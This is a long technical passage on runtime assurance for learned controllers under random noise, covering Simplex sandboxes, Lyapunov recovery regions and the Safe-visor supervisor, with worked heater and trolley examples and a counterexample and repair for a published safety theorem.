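Simulation is much faster, and a large computer could run three billion simulated trials of a pendulum. But the result applies only to the simulator. If the simulator leaves out something that topples one real pendulum in a million, no number of simulated runs will reveal it. An engineer can also search for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random, as Bak and Tran did when they worked backwards from collisions. This can expose faults much sooner, but a search that finds nothing does not by itself give a probability of failure.

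### Why retraining starts the count again

The formula for n assumes that every run tests the same controller, on the same plant, under the same conditions as in later use. A retrained network is a different controller, so runs of the old network do not count towards the 6,000. The two networks may agree in nearly every state but differ in the few states from which accidents begin, which test runs seldom visit. Engineers can still use the old runs, for example to replay earlier failures.

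Retraining and retesting after each failure also raises the chance that a network passes by luck. A network with a violation probability of exactly 0.05% has a 5% chance of passing 6,000 runs. If engineers test ten such networks in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A report that describes only the final, successful series of tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

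A change in the surroundings has a similar effect, even if the network stays the same. Suppose the pendulum passed 6,000 runs in a closed room and someone then moves it next to a door. If a strong draught now occurs in 1% of runs and topples the pendulum in half of those, the violation probability is at least 0.5%, ten times the limit the tests supported.

Proofs also depend on the conditions. If the noise on the toy pendulum becomes 20% stronger, the bound from V = exp(100x²) rises from about 3.5 in a billion to about 130 in a billion. The engineer can find the new bound by repeating a calculation, while physical tests would have to start again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers keep the written specifications of learned components under version control and update them along with the model,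 its training data and the conditions of use.

### The practical limits of verification

These results do not show that verifying a learned controller under noise is impossible in principle. Once the engineer fixes the plant, the network, the noise and the horizon, the violation probability is a definite number, and for a pendulum a computer can find a useful bound on it. Network verification is NP-complete, but that result concerns the worst case and does not prevent a computer from finding this bound.

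Scale is a more serious obstacle. A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10,000 points for a pendulum and 10^24 for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. A computer checking a billion points per second would need about 30 million years to check the quadrotor's grid. Lechner and colleagues say this exponential growth is the main limitation of their method, and suggest using finer grids only where necessary. Two of the ARCH-COMP tools could handle a quadrotor because they avoid such a grid, but only without random noise and for five seconds of flight. Vehicles and robots are now starting to use much larger networks. Zheng and colleagues write that formal verification faces "severe scalability and specification challenges" when applied directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

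Noise makes each calculation harder and requires an assumption about how the noise behaves. The result is then valid only until the controller changes, and learned controllers change often because retraining is one of the main ways to improve them.

A sandbox's proof does not involve the network, so the network's size does not matter, and engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But a change to the plant still invalidates the proof.

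## The Simplex architecture: switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is a well-known sandbox of this kind. It combines a high-performing unverified controller with a fallback controller simple enough to analyse. A supervisor monitors the plant and switches to the fallback controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

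Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. A small trusted layer can let the fast program rearrange a list, check whether the result is in order, and run the slow program if it is not or if the fast one takes too long. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. A controller's command is harder to check, because often nobody knows what the correct command is. Sha proposes accepting any command after which the fallback controller could still stabilise the plant.

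Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. A fallback controller can be much simpler. In Auto GCAS, a flight-tested system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

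### The recovery region

A trolley runs on a straight track with a wall one metre from the middle on each side. Its state is its position x, in metres from the middle, and its speed v, in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The safe set contains every state in which the trolley is between the walls, but in some of these states no command can prevent a crash. For example, the trolley may be moving at 1.5 m/s towards a wall 0.2 m away, when it needs 0.75 m to stop.

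The supervisor therefore has to keep the trolley in a smaller set, the recovery region, which contains only states from which the fallback controller will keep it safe. Suppose that the fallback controller acts like a spring that pulls the trolley towards the middle and a damper that slows it down:

u = −x − v

To find a recovery region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a number V, calculated from the state, that never rises while the fallback controller is in charge. Energy is a natural choice here, because a damper can only remove it:

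V = x² + v²

The position changes at the rate v and the speed at the rate u, so V changes at the rate

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²

which is never positive. If V is at most 1 when the fallback controller takes over, it stays at most 1. Since x² cannot exceed V, the trolley never goes past a wall. The states in which V is at most 1 are a level set of V, and on a graph of speed against position they form a disc. The fallback controller never needs more than 1.42 m/s² inside this disc, which the motor can supply.

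Suppose that the supervisor checks commands ten times a second. It has to predict the trolley's motion and accept a command only if V will stay at or below 1 until the next check. Checking that the trolley is inside the disc now is not enough. For example, V is 0.92 when the trolley is 60 cm from the middle and moving at 0.75 m/s, but if the unverified controller orders full acceleration towards the wall, V is 1.28 a tenth of a second later. If the supervisor rejects a command, the fallback controller takes over and V cannot rise. The trolley therefore stays in the disc whatever the unverified controller does.

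This region is conservative, meaning it leaves out many recoverable states. When the trolley crosses the middle at 1.4 m/s, V is 1.96, yet the fallback controller would stop it 76 cm from the middle. Because V uses the square of the speed, it is the same whether the trolley is moving towards the nearest wall or away from it. Full braking could prevent a crash from any state in a region about twice the area of the disc. Each omitted recoverable state may cause the supervisor to reject a harmless command.

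A Lyapunov function like this one also does not show how quickly the trolley recovers. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing fallback controller designs for setting no deadline for recovery.

### Larger regions through reachability

In their 2011 paper on sandboxing controllers, Bak and colleagues derived the switching rule by backward reachability, which does not require the recovery region to be an ellipse. For the trolley example, a computer would start with the states in which the trolley hits a wall and trace the fallback controller's motion backwards to find every state that leads to a crash. All the other states between the walls belong to the recovery region, including the one at the middle with a speed of 1.4 m/s. The supervisor has to switch before any command could carry the trolley into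 a state that leads to a crash.

Working backwards in advance takes a lot of computation when the plant has many state variables. Zhong and colleagues describe later work that combines a Lyapunov region with reachability calculations while the plant is running. If a command would take the trolley out of the disc, the supervisor could calculate how the trolley would move from there under the fallback controller, and accept the command if the trolley would return to the disc without crashing. This lets the unverified controller operate in a much larger region, but the calculation has to finish before the next command is due.

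### A neural network that balances a real pendulum

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex sandbox for a neural network that keeps a pendulum upright at the end of a horizontal arm by turning the arm with a motor. The four state variables are the angles of the arm and the pendulum and their rates of change. The network has one hidden layer of 128 units, and an evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation, with random pushes so that it would learn to resist them.

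The fallback controller is a linear formula like the trolley's. V is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the four state variables, and the recovery region is the four-dimensional ellipsoid where V is below 1. An optimisation program computed the weights that make this ellipsoid as large as possible. The supervisor runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback controller when V reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when V falls below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might alternate rapidly when V is near it.

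The network runs on Linux, while the supervisor and the fallback controller run on a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, keeps a crash or an attack on the Linux side from reaching the trusted side. The supervisor also switches to the fallback controller if the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest response took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period.

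In the test, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it further towards a fall. The supervisor switched to the fallback controller, which brought the pendulum almost upright, and the network then resumed control. Nesti and colleagues show one such recovery but give no failure rate.

Their supervisor checks the pendulum's current state rather than predicting its next one. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited. They argue that the ellipsoid is conservative enough that the pendulum should still be recoverable just outside it, and in their experiments it always was. They also simulated the fallback controller from many points on the ellipsoid's surface while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. The pendulum recovered every time, but they note that testing a sample of points cannot provide an absolute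 guarantee.

They also sandboxed a network that steers a small rover along a corridor. They set the rover's safety zones by experiment instead of calculating a Lyapunov function, because its wheels slip on the floor. The supervisor limits the speed in the outer zones and stops the rover in the innermost. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

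### Regions that depend on the path ahead

A recovery region can also be too small because it has to be valid under every condition the plant may meet. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Whether a fallback controller can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction, so a region valid for every bend contains only the states that are recoverable on all of them.

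Jäger and colleagues divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and used reachability analysis to calculate a region for each range, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. While the robot drives, the supervisor estimates how the path will bend during the time a recovery could take and keeps only the states that are recoverable for all the ranges involved. This step is quick because the difficult calculations are already done.

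The robot also had two fallback controllers, a slow one with a larger region and a fast one that returns to the path sooner. In 4,000 simulated runs with the unverified controller's steering reversed for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 98 cm from its path. Having both fallback controllers gave a modest gain, letting the robot drift 44 cm on average before the supervisor switched, compared with 41 and 39 cm with only one.

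These simulations used the same equations as the proof. Jäger and colleagues then tried a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally a real robot. The table shows how far the robot strayed on circular paths, depending on how far ahead the supervisor predicted each command's effect.

| Prediction | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
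| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof required predicting only 0.05 seconds ahead, the robot's control period, but this failed badly on the real robot. Predicting further ahead adds a safety margin because the supervisor switches earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found how far ahead was necessary by trial, not by proof. They suggest including slip and motor delays in the model so that they can calculate the margin instead.

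The last test used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. With a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 41 cm of its path in all three runs, and the supervisor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs are enough to show that the design works on a real robot, but not to estimate a low violation probability.

### Doing without a trusted fallback controller

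For a complicated plant, the fallback controller may be as hard to verify as the unverified one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues avoid this problem in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) by checking plans instead of controllers. At each step the unverified controller proposes a command, and a second controller, also unverified, adds commands that should bring the plant to safety. For a car, the plan might be to execute the proposed command, steer to the side of the road and stop. The supervisor checks whether the whole plan keeps the plant safe forever. If it does, the supervisor stores the plan and executes its first command. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed. The plant must start with a safe plan, and from then on it always has one, even if both controllers fail.

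Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards each other from points on a circle. For the second controller, they used neural networks from the ACAS Xu work. When the networks flew three aircraft without the supervisor, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the supervisor, which required at least 1,500 feet of separation, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

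The supervisor checked these flights by simulating them without disturbances. In a separate experiment with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues allowed small bounded disturbances, and the supervisor calculated an enclosure of all possible paths in about 2 milliseconds. A stored plan cannot react to a disturbance, so the enclosures can grow along the plan and force the supervisor to reject it. With unbounded noise, no plan is safe for every possible disturbance, so the supervisor could not accept any plan.

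### Bounded designs under Gaussian noise

Suppose vibration gives the trolley a random acceleration that changes every tenth of a second and follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². The engineer assumes it never exceeds three standard deviations, or 0.15 m/s². Whatever their timing, pushes within this limit can displace the trolley by at most 21 cm while the fallback controller is in charge. The engineer can allow for this by shrinking the disc to a radius of 0.79, because vibration cannot push a trolley past a wall if it would otherwise stay within 79 cm of the middle.

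Gaussian noise exceeds three standard deviations in about 0.27% of steps. The probability that this happens at least once in 600 steps, or one minute, is

1 − 0.9973^600 ≈ 0.80

An exceedance need not cause an accident. A push of four standard deviations exceeds the limit by 0.05 m/s² for a tenth of a second, and this excess moves the trolley less than 3 mm. To reach the wall, the trolley would also need to start at the edge of the disc and receive nearly the strongest permitted push at almost every step, in time with its own swings. Pushes in opposite directions usually cancel, so the typical displacement is about 1 cm.

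The proof nevertheless does not apply to that run, because it assumes that no push exceeds 0.15 m/s². A safety violation under the fallback controller requires at least one push above that limit, so the engineer can conclude only that the probability of a violation over 600 steps is at most 80%. The true probability is far lower, but the engineer cannot show that with this design.

A wider bound can solve the problem, but it shrinks the recovery region. With a limit of six standard deviations, which was too wide for a proof about the toy pendulum, the trolley easily meets a 1% violation budget. The pushes could now displace the trolley by 42 cm, so the highest speed at which it may cross the middle falls from 0.79 to 0.58 m/s, which would hardly matter for some tasks.

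Many real disturbances are also bounded. A motor has a maximum torque, and a fan can move only so much air. If vibration from a nearby machine causes the pushes, the bound is the strongest push the machine can produce. That bound has to come from knowledge of the machine. The largest push measured in an hour is not a bound, because a stronger one may come in the next hour.

A justified limit can also become outdated. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the plant responds, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They replace the usual fallback controller with one that tolerates such faults. According to Zhong and colleagues, a related variant, L1-Simplex, estimates the error in a linear model while the plant runs and compensates for it. Both variants still use Lyapunov recovery regions, and neither provides a guarantee against unbounded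 random noise.

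## A room heater: a sandbox that limits the probability of failure

The Simplex designs above can't guarantee anything without a limit on the disturbance. In 2019, Zhong and colleagues published a sandbox that needs no such limit, which they believed to be the first for plants with random noise. Its supervisor estimates the probability that the plant will leave the safe set before the horizon ends, rather than keeping the plant in a recovery region. It accepts a command only if this estimate stays within the violation budget. They called the design Safe-visor, a blend of "supervisor" and "safety advisor", the latter being their name for the fallback controller.

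Their first test was the heated room, which has to stay between 19 and 21 °C for 40 nine-minute steps, with at most a 1% probability of leaving that range. To make the test hard, they started the room at 19.01 °C, just above the lower limit, and used an unverified controller that always orders the heater off.

### A room with 2,000 temperatures

A computer cannot calculate the risk separately for infinitely many temperatures, so Zhong and colleagues replaced the model of the room with a finite abstraction. They divided the safe set into 2,000 cells, each 0.001 °C wide, and the range of heater settings, from 0 to 0.6, into 25 cells, each 0.024 wide. A single temperature or setting represents each cell. All temperatures outside the safe set form one extra state, the sink, which the model can never leave because a single excursion counts as a failure.

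For each of the 50,000 combinations of temperature and setting, the computer calculates the probability that the room's temperature will be in each cell one step later. The heater model gives the average next temperature, and the bell curve around that average gives the probabilities. From 20 °C with a setting of 0.3, for example, the average is 19.99 °C, and each of the cells closest to it has a probability of about 0.2%. The complete model is a table of about 100 million of these probabilities.

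The paper does not specify which point represents each cell. If it is the centre, the settings run from 0.012 to 0.588, so the fallback controller can neither switch the heater off completely nor turn it up fully.

The guarantee applies to this finite model. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that the 2019 proof ignores the error that the grid introduces. The proof also assumes that the noise has exactly the stated distribution.

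### The least possible risk

The next step is to find out how safe the room can be if safety is the only aim. Let V*ₙ(x) be the lowest violation probability that any controller can achieve from temperature x with n steps left. With no steps left the answer is obvious: V*₀ is 0 in every safe cell and 1 in the sink. The computer then works backwards from the end of the horizon:

V*ₙ₊₁(x) = min over u of Σ T(y | x, u) V*ₙ(y)

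Here T(y | x, u) is the probability of moving from x to y under setting u, and the sum runs over all cells y, including the sink. For each setting, the computer averages the risk that will remain after the step. It keeps the lowest of the 25 averages and records the setting that produced it.

After 40 rounds, the recorded settings form a complete fallback controller, a lookup table that gives the safest setting for each temperature and number of remaining steps. The same calculation produces the V* values that the supervisor needs.

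The first round is simple enough to do by hand. This table shows some results calculated from the heater model, using the centre of each cell of settings to represent the whole cell. These results are not from the paper.

| Temperature now | Safest setting | Average next temperature | Least risk over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.01 °C | 0.588 | 19.48 °C | 0.81% |
| 19.20 °C | 0.588 | 19.66 °C | 0.05% |
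| 20.00 °C | 0.300 | 19.99 °C | 0.00006% |
| 20.80 °C | 0.012 | 20.34 °C | 0.05% |
| 20.99 °C | 0.012 | 20.52 °C | 0.86% |

The fallback controller steers the temperature as close to the middle of the safe set as the heater allows. Nearly all the risk is at the edges. Starting from 19.01 °C, the lowest achievable risk over the whole six hours is about 0.83%, which is most of the 1% budget. Of that, 0.81 percentage points come from the first nine minutes.

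The edges also seem to explain why the horizon is only 40 steps, the most for which V* stays within the budget in every cell. The worst cell is the hottest one, just below 21 °C. There the weakest setting, 0.012, leaves a risk of about 0.98% in the first step and another 0.02% in the second, for a total of just under 1%. Each later step adds less than one in a million, so a few dozen more use up the budget. The same hand calculation suggests that the horizon could have been more than ten times as long if the grid had included the settings 0 and 0.6.

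### The supervisor's rule

Before accepting a command, the supervisor would ideally calculate the violation probability of the whole loop, assuming the fallback controller takes over afterwards. It cannot calculate this probability, because the result also depends on what the unverified controller would have done if the noise had taken the room to other temperatures, and nobody can predict that controller's commands.

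Zhong and colleagues therefore devised a rule that uses only the temperatures and commands of the present run. At step k, the supervisor accepts the proposed command if

(1 − p(0)) × (1 − p(1)) × … × (1 − p(k−1)) × (1 − e(k)) ≥ 1 − η

Here p(t) is the probability, judged from the temperature and the command at the earlier step t, that the room would leave the safe set during that step. The past factors therefore record the risks that the room has already survived. The last factor concerns the future. If the supervisor accepts the command, the room moves to some new cell y, and the fallback controller could then limit the remaining risk to V*(y). The number e(k) is the average of this risk over all possible next cells:

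e(k) = Σ T(y | x(k), u(k)) V*(y), with H − k − 1 steps left

The sink counts as 1 in this average, so e(k) includes the risk of failing immediately as well as the risk of failing later.

The next table follows the rule through part of a possible run, again by hand calculation. The unverified controller proposes "heater off" every time.

| Temperature | Product of past factors | e(k) with the heater off | Left side of the rule | Decision |
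|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.01 °C, at the start | 1 | 98% | 0.016 | reject |
| 19.5 °C | 0.9919 | 40% | 0.59 | reject |
| 20.1 °C | 0.9919 | 0.08% | 0.9911 | accept |
| 20.1 °C, later | 0.9912 | 0.08% | 0.9904 | accept |
| 20.1 °C, later still | 0.9904 | 0.08% | 0.9896 | reject |

At the start, switching the heater off would bring the room to 18.57 °C on average, with a 98% chance of leaving the safe set. The supervisor rejects this action, and the fallback controller uses its strongest setting instead. That step still has a 0.81% risk, so the product of past factors falls to 0.9919 before the supervisor has accepted any action.

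At 20.1 °C the same command is fairly harmless, and the supervisor accepts it twice. The third time, it rejects the command at the same temperature because the earlier risks have left too little of the budget. This is why Zhong and colleagues call their supervisor history-based.

The rule is quick to apply. At each step, the supervisor updates the product by multiplying the previous one by a single new factor. To find e(k), it adds up 2,001 terms computed from values already in the tables.

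### What the simulations showed

Zhong and colleagues simulated the room a million times. They also ran a million simulations of a second plant, a 500-metre stretch of road with two entries and one exit. A traffic light that can change every six seconds controls one of the entries, and the traffic density must stay below 20. The grid for the road has 20,000 states.

| | Heated room | Road traffic |
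|---|---|---|
| Violation budget | 1% | 0.05% |
| Horizon | 40 steps (6 hours) | 8,186 steps (13.64 hours) |
| Safe runs with the sandbox | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Safe runs with only the fallback controller | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Safe runs with only the unverified controller | 0% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 19.12% | 8.51% |
| Average time per check | 33.42 microseconds | 31.83 microseconds |

Both plants stayed within their limits. For the room, the fallback controller alone failed in 0.82% of runs, close to the 0.83% from the hand calculation. With the sandbox, the failure rate rose to 0.98%, so the supervisor let the unverified controller use nearly all of the remaining margin below the 1% limit. The standard error over a million runs is about 0.01 percentage points, so the result is only about two standard errors below the limit.

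The time per check is negligible for plants that need a new command every nine minutes or every six seconds. It would also be short enough for a drone that needs ten commands a second, if the drone's table were no bigger.

Both unverified controllers followed crude fixed rules and were not learned. The heater controller always ordered "off", and the traffic controller switched between green and red at every step, whatever the density. They test safety severely, because each breaks the safety rule in every run if nothing stops it. But they have no useful task to perform, so the simulations cannot show how well a good controller would work inside the sandbox.

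The acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. In the room, the supervisor accepted seven or eight of the 40 commands in an average run. It can only have accepted them when the room was fairly warm, and at about 20.5 °C the fallback controller would turn the heater down to its lowest setting anyway. The low starting temperature also reduces the rate. If the room started at 20 °C, the fallback controller's risk over six hours would be only a few in 100,000, leaving almost the whole budget for the unverified controller.

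The traffic results have a more serious problem, since the constants in the paper cannot have produced them. With those constants, the model is

x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) + 3u(k) + 6 + w(k)

where u(k) is 1 for green and 0 for red, and w(k) has a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. If the light is red when the density is just below 20, the next density is 18 on average, and it has an 8% chance of exceeding 20. The horizon is supposed to keep this risk below 0.05% from every cell. Even if the light stayed red all the time, the density would fluctuate around 15 and exceed 20 about once in 430 steps, so the road would almost never stay safe for 8,186 steps.

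A misprint may be the cause. In the paper, three cars per step pass the traffic light and six use the other entry. Swapping these two numbers would lower the risk from a density of 20 with a red light to about 0.02%, which would make results like those in the table plausible.

### A gap in the proof

The simulations tested one unverified controller per plant, from one starting point, but Zhong and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.4 that the violation probability in the finite model stays within the budget for any unverified controller. The proof has a gap, and the theorem is false as stated.

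Zhong and colleagues begin with the probability that the loop survives the whole horizon, written as a nested sum over all the states it could visit. Starting from the last step, they replace the terms in each sum with the smallest one. This leaves a product along a single worst path, which is a lower bound on the survival probability. The product looks just like the left side of the supervisor's rule. They assert that the supervisor keeps the product at or above 1 − η on every path, which would complete the proof.

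However, the supervisor enforces the inequality only for commands it accepts. When it rejects a command, the fallback controller acts instead, and its command is not guaranteed to satisfy the inequality. If the plant is in a bad enough state, no command can satisfy it.

A small counterexample, not taken from any of the papers, shows that this matters. The plant must survive two steps, and the budget is 10%.

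| State | Command | Fails | Moves to A | Moves to B | Safe for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unverified | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Start | fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | unverified | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| A | fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | either | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

With one step left, the least possible risk is 0 in A and 0.1 in B. For the unverified command at the start, the supervisor therefore calculates

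e(0) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.1

There are no past factors yet, so the left side of the rule is 0.9. This equals 1 − η, so the supervisor accepts.

If the plant moves to A, the past factor is 0.95. The unverified command in A has a risk of 0.05, so the left side is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the supervisor accepts again. If the plant moves to B, the unverified command has a risk of 0.1, so the left side is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The supervisor rejects the command, but the fallback command has the same risk.

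The violation probability of the whole loop is therefore

0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.1225

which is 12.25%, well over the budget of 10%. The exact tie at the start is not to blame. With a budget of 10.5%, the supervisor would make the same decisions, and the loop would still exceed it.

The supervisor uses part of the budget twice. When it accepts the first command, half of the 10% covers the chance of failing immediately and the other half covers the risk in B. If the plant then reaches A, the danger in B has passed, and the rule lets the unverified controller use the second half for something else. But half of all runs go to B, and that part of the budget must still cover the risk there. On those runs the product is 0.855, which contradicts the assertion in the proof.

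The later versions of the design have the same gap. Zhong and colleagues extended the rule to more complicated safety requirements in 2021 and to plants with an adversary in 2022. Both papers keep the product of past factors, and both proofs rely on the same assertion about every path. A plant with only a few states can serve as its own finite abstraction, and the new rules then reduce to the 2019 rule, so the counterexample applies to them as well.

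### How far the risk can exceed the budget

For the heated room, the possible excess is limited because the fallback controller, acting alone, has at most a 1% risk of failure from every cell. Any run then has at most two parts.

In the first part, the product of past factors stays at 0.99 or more. The probability of failing in this part is therefore at most 1%. The second part begins if the room reaches a temperature where the fallback controller's next step will push the product below 0.99. The product can never rise again, so the supervisor rejects every command from then on. The fallback controller is now in charge for good, and its risk from any cell is at most 1%. The room survives both parts with a probability of at least

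0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

The violation probability in the finite model is therefore at most 1.99%, whatever the unverified controller does. This bound is about twice the 1% stated in the theorem.

The argument fails if the fallback controller cannot meet the budget from every state. Theorem 3.4 and the corresponding theorems from 2021 and 2022 omit this condition. Suppose that each unverified command has a 1% chance of taking the plant into a trap, a state from which it will fail at the next step under any command. The fallback command carries no risk outside the trap. With a budget of 1%, e(k) is 0.01, so the supervisor accepts the first command.

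If the plant avoids the trap, the supervisor accepts the next command too. The first command could not cause an immediate failure, only a failure one step later, so its past factor is 1 and the supervisor has no record of the risk. The same happens at every step. Over a horizon of 40 steps, 39 commands can lead to the trap in time to cause a failure, and the violation probability is

1 − 0.99^39 ≈ 0.32

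or 32 times the budget. Real plants do have states like the trap. The trolley moving fast towards a nearby wall was still inside the safe set, but no command could prevent the crash.

### A repair

The rule can be repaired by carrying a budget forward from step to step. This version does not appear in any of the three papers. The supervisor stores one number, b(k), which is the risk that the loop may still take from its present state. It starts at b(0) = η. The supervisor calculates e(k) as before, but now accepts the command if

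e(k) ≤ b(k)

The difference b(k) − e(k) is the slack, the part of the budget that the command does not need. When the plant has moved to its next state y, the new budget is

b(k+1) = V*(y) + slack

The new budget is thus the unavoidable risk in the plant's new state plus whatever was left of the old budget. If the supervisor rejects the command, it repeats the calculation with the fallback command. The fallback command always fits the budget, because its e(k) is the least possible risk from the present state, and b(k) is never lower than that. This requires only that V* not exceed η at the start.

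The average of V*(y) over all possible next states is e(k), by definition. The average of the new budget is therefore e(k) plus the slack, which is exactly b(k). Since the budget neither rises nor falls on average at any step, its average at the end of the horizon is still η. At that point it is at least 1 in every run that has failed, since V* is 1 in the sink, and at least 0 in every other run. This gives

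P(the plant leaves the safe set within H steps) ≤ E[b(H)] = η

The reasoning is the same as for supermartingale certificates, with b(k) in the place of V.

In the counterexample, the first command uses the whole budget of 0.1. A plant that reaches A receives a budget of 0, so the supervisor rejects the unverified command there and uses the fallback command, which carries no risk. A plant that reaches B receives a budget of 0.1, which equals the risk it faces. The total risk is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.1, as the designer intended. In the example with the trap, the supervisor accepts only the first command, so the violation probability is 1%.

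For the run in the earlier table, the repaired rule leads to the same decisions. The fallback controller's own risk from 19.01 °C is 0.83%, which leaves a slack of 0.17% in the budget. Switching the heater off at 20.1 °C uses nearly 0.08% each time, so the supervisor can accept the command twice but not a third time.

The two rules differ more when the noise happens to cool the room. Suppose it cools the room to 19.01 °C twice in one run, and each time the fallback controller has to take a step with a 0.81% risk. Under the 2019 rule, the product of past factors falls to 0.9919 × 0.9919 = 0.984, and the supervisor rejects every command from the unverified controller for the rest of the run, even one identical to the command the fallback controller is about to give. This may be one reason for the low acceptance rate in the traffic simulations. Under the repaired rule, the budget rises along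 with V* when the room cools, so the slack remains and the unverified controller can resume once the room is warm again.

When a plant has escaped a danger by luck, the repaired rule is stricter than the original. It does not restore the part of the failure budget spent on that danger, because that part still has to cover the runs that did not escape. The repair could raise or lower the overall acceptance rate, depending on the plant and the unverified controller. It takes little extra work to try, since it uses the same tables of T and V* and stores only one more number.

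## Two cars and an electric motor: richer safety rules and larger models

The sandbox for the heated room could only enforce rules about staying inside a fixed range. Its guarantee applied to a grid of temperatures rather than to the room itself, and its tables would become impossibly large for a plant with many state variables. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues published a version that addresses all three limits and tested it in simulation on a car following another car and on an electric motor.

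### A rule that depends on the past

The state of the two cars consists of the distance between them, the follower's speed and the leader's speed. The controller accelerates or brakes the follower with a command u between −8 and 8. Each step changes the distance as follows:

distance(k+1) = distance(k) − 0.15 × follower's speed + 0.15 × leader's speed − 0.03u(k) + 0.006w(k)

The noise w(k) is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and it also disturbs the leader's speed. Zhong and colleagues give no units.

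The follower has to bring the distance to between 0 and 3 and then keep it there for three more steps, all within eight steps. The distance must also stay between 0 and 10 throughout. A fixed safe set of distances cannot express this rule, because a distance of 3.5 is allowed while the follower is still approaching but not during the three steps after it arrives.

A deterministic finite automaton can represent the rule. It has a finite number of states. At each step it reads one label, and the label and its current state determine its next state. For the cars, the label is "near" for a distance from 0 to 3, "far" for a distance above 3 and up to 10, and "out" for anything else. This table shows an automaton for the rule.

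| Present state | After "near" | After "far" | After "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | one reading | waiting | failed |
| one reading | two readings | failed | failed |
| two readings | three readings | failed | failed |
| three readings | done | failed | failed |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Suppose the distances are 4.6, 3.5, 2.8, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.2. The automaton stays in "waiting" for the first two, counts one, two and three readings at 2.8, 2.3 and 2.1, and reaches "done" at 2.2. If the distance had risen from 2.3 to 3.1, the automaton would have moved to "failed". The table allows the follower only one attempt, which is the strict reading of the rule.

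The cars' state alone no longer determines what the controller should do next. At a distance of 2.5 the follower may need three more readings or only one. As with the room whose walls store heat, the remedy is to add the missing information to the state. The new state is a pair (x, q), where x is the plant's state and q is the automaton's. At each step the plant moves from x to x′ at random, and the label of x′ determines the next q. This combined model is called the product of the plant and the automaton. It has the Markov property again, so a computer can calculate the least possible risk backwards from the horizon, as it did for the room. The computer now needs a value for every pair, but the table of transition probabilities does not grow, because the automaton adds no randomness.

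The motor has a different kind of rule, with a failure to avoid but no goal to reach. Its speed must stay between 4.71 and 7.85 radians per second, and its current between 0 and 2.4. If the speed ever enters the range from 5.89 to 6.68, it must stay between 5.50 and 7.07 from then on. An automaton needs only three states for this rule: one for the wide limits, one for the narrow limits and one for failure. A later design, *Safe-sec-visor Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems*, handles security rules together with safety rules.

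### How far the plant can drift from its model

The heated room shows how the error from replacing a continuous plant with a grid can build up. A model room on a coarse grid of cells 0.1 °C wide starts at the same temperature as the real room and has the same heater setting and noise, but after each step a computer rounds its temperature to the middle of a cell. Each rounding can add up to 0.05 °C to the gap between the two rooms. At the setting that holds the room at 20 °C, an existing gap shrinks by less than 4% per step. Over 40 steps the gap could therefore grow to about 1 °C, half the width of the safe set.

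The fallback controller can prevent this by adjusting the real heater. Near 20 °C, raising the setting by 0.032 warms the next temperature by about 0.05 °C. If the real room is 0.05 °C colder than the model room, this correction closes the gap in one step, leaving only the new rounding error, so the gap never exceeds 0.05 °C. The real heater runs from 0 to 0.6, so the model room can use only settings from about 0.03 to 0.57 to leave range for corrections.

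The formula that turns a command for the model into a command for the plant is the interface function:

u = ν(x, x̂, û)

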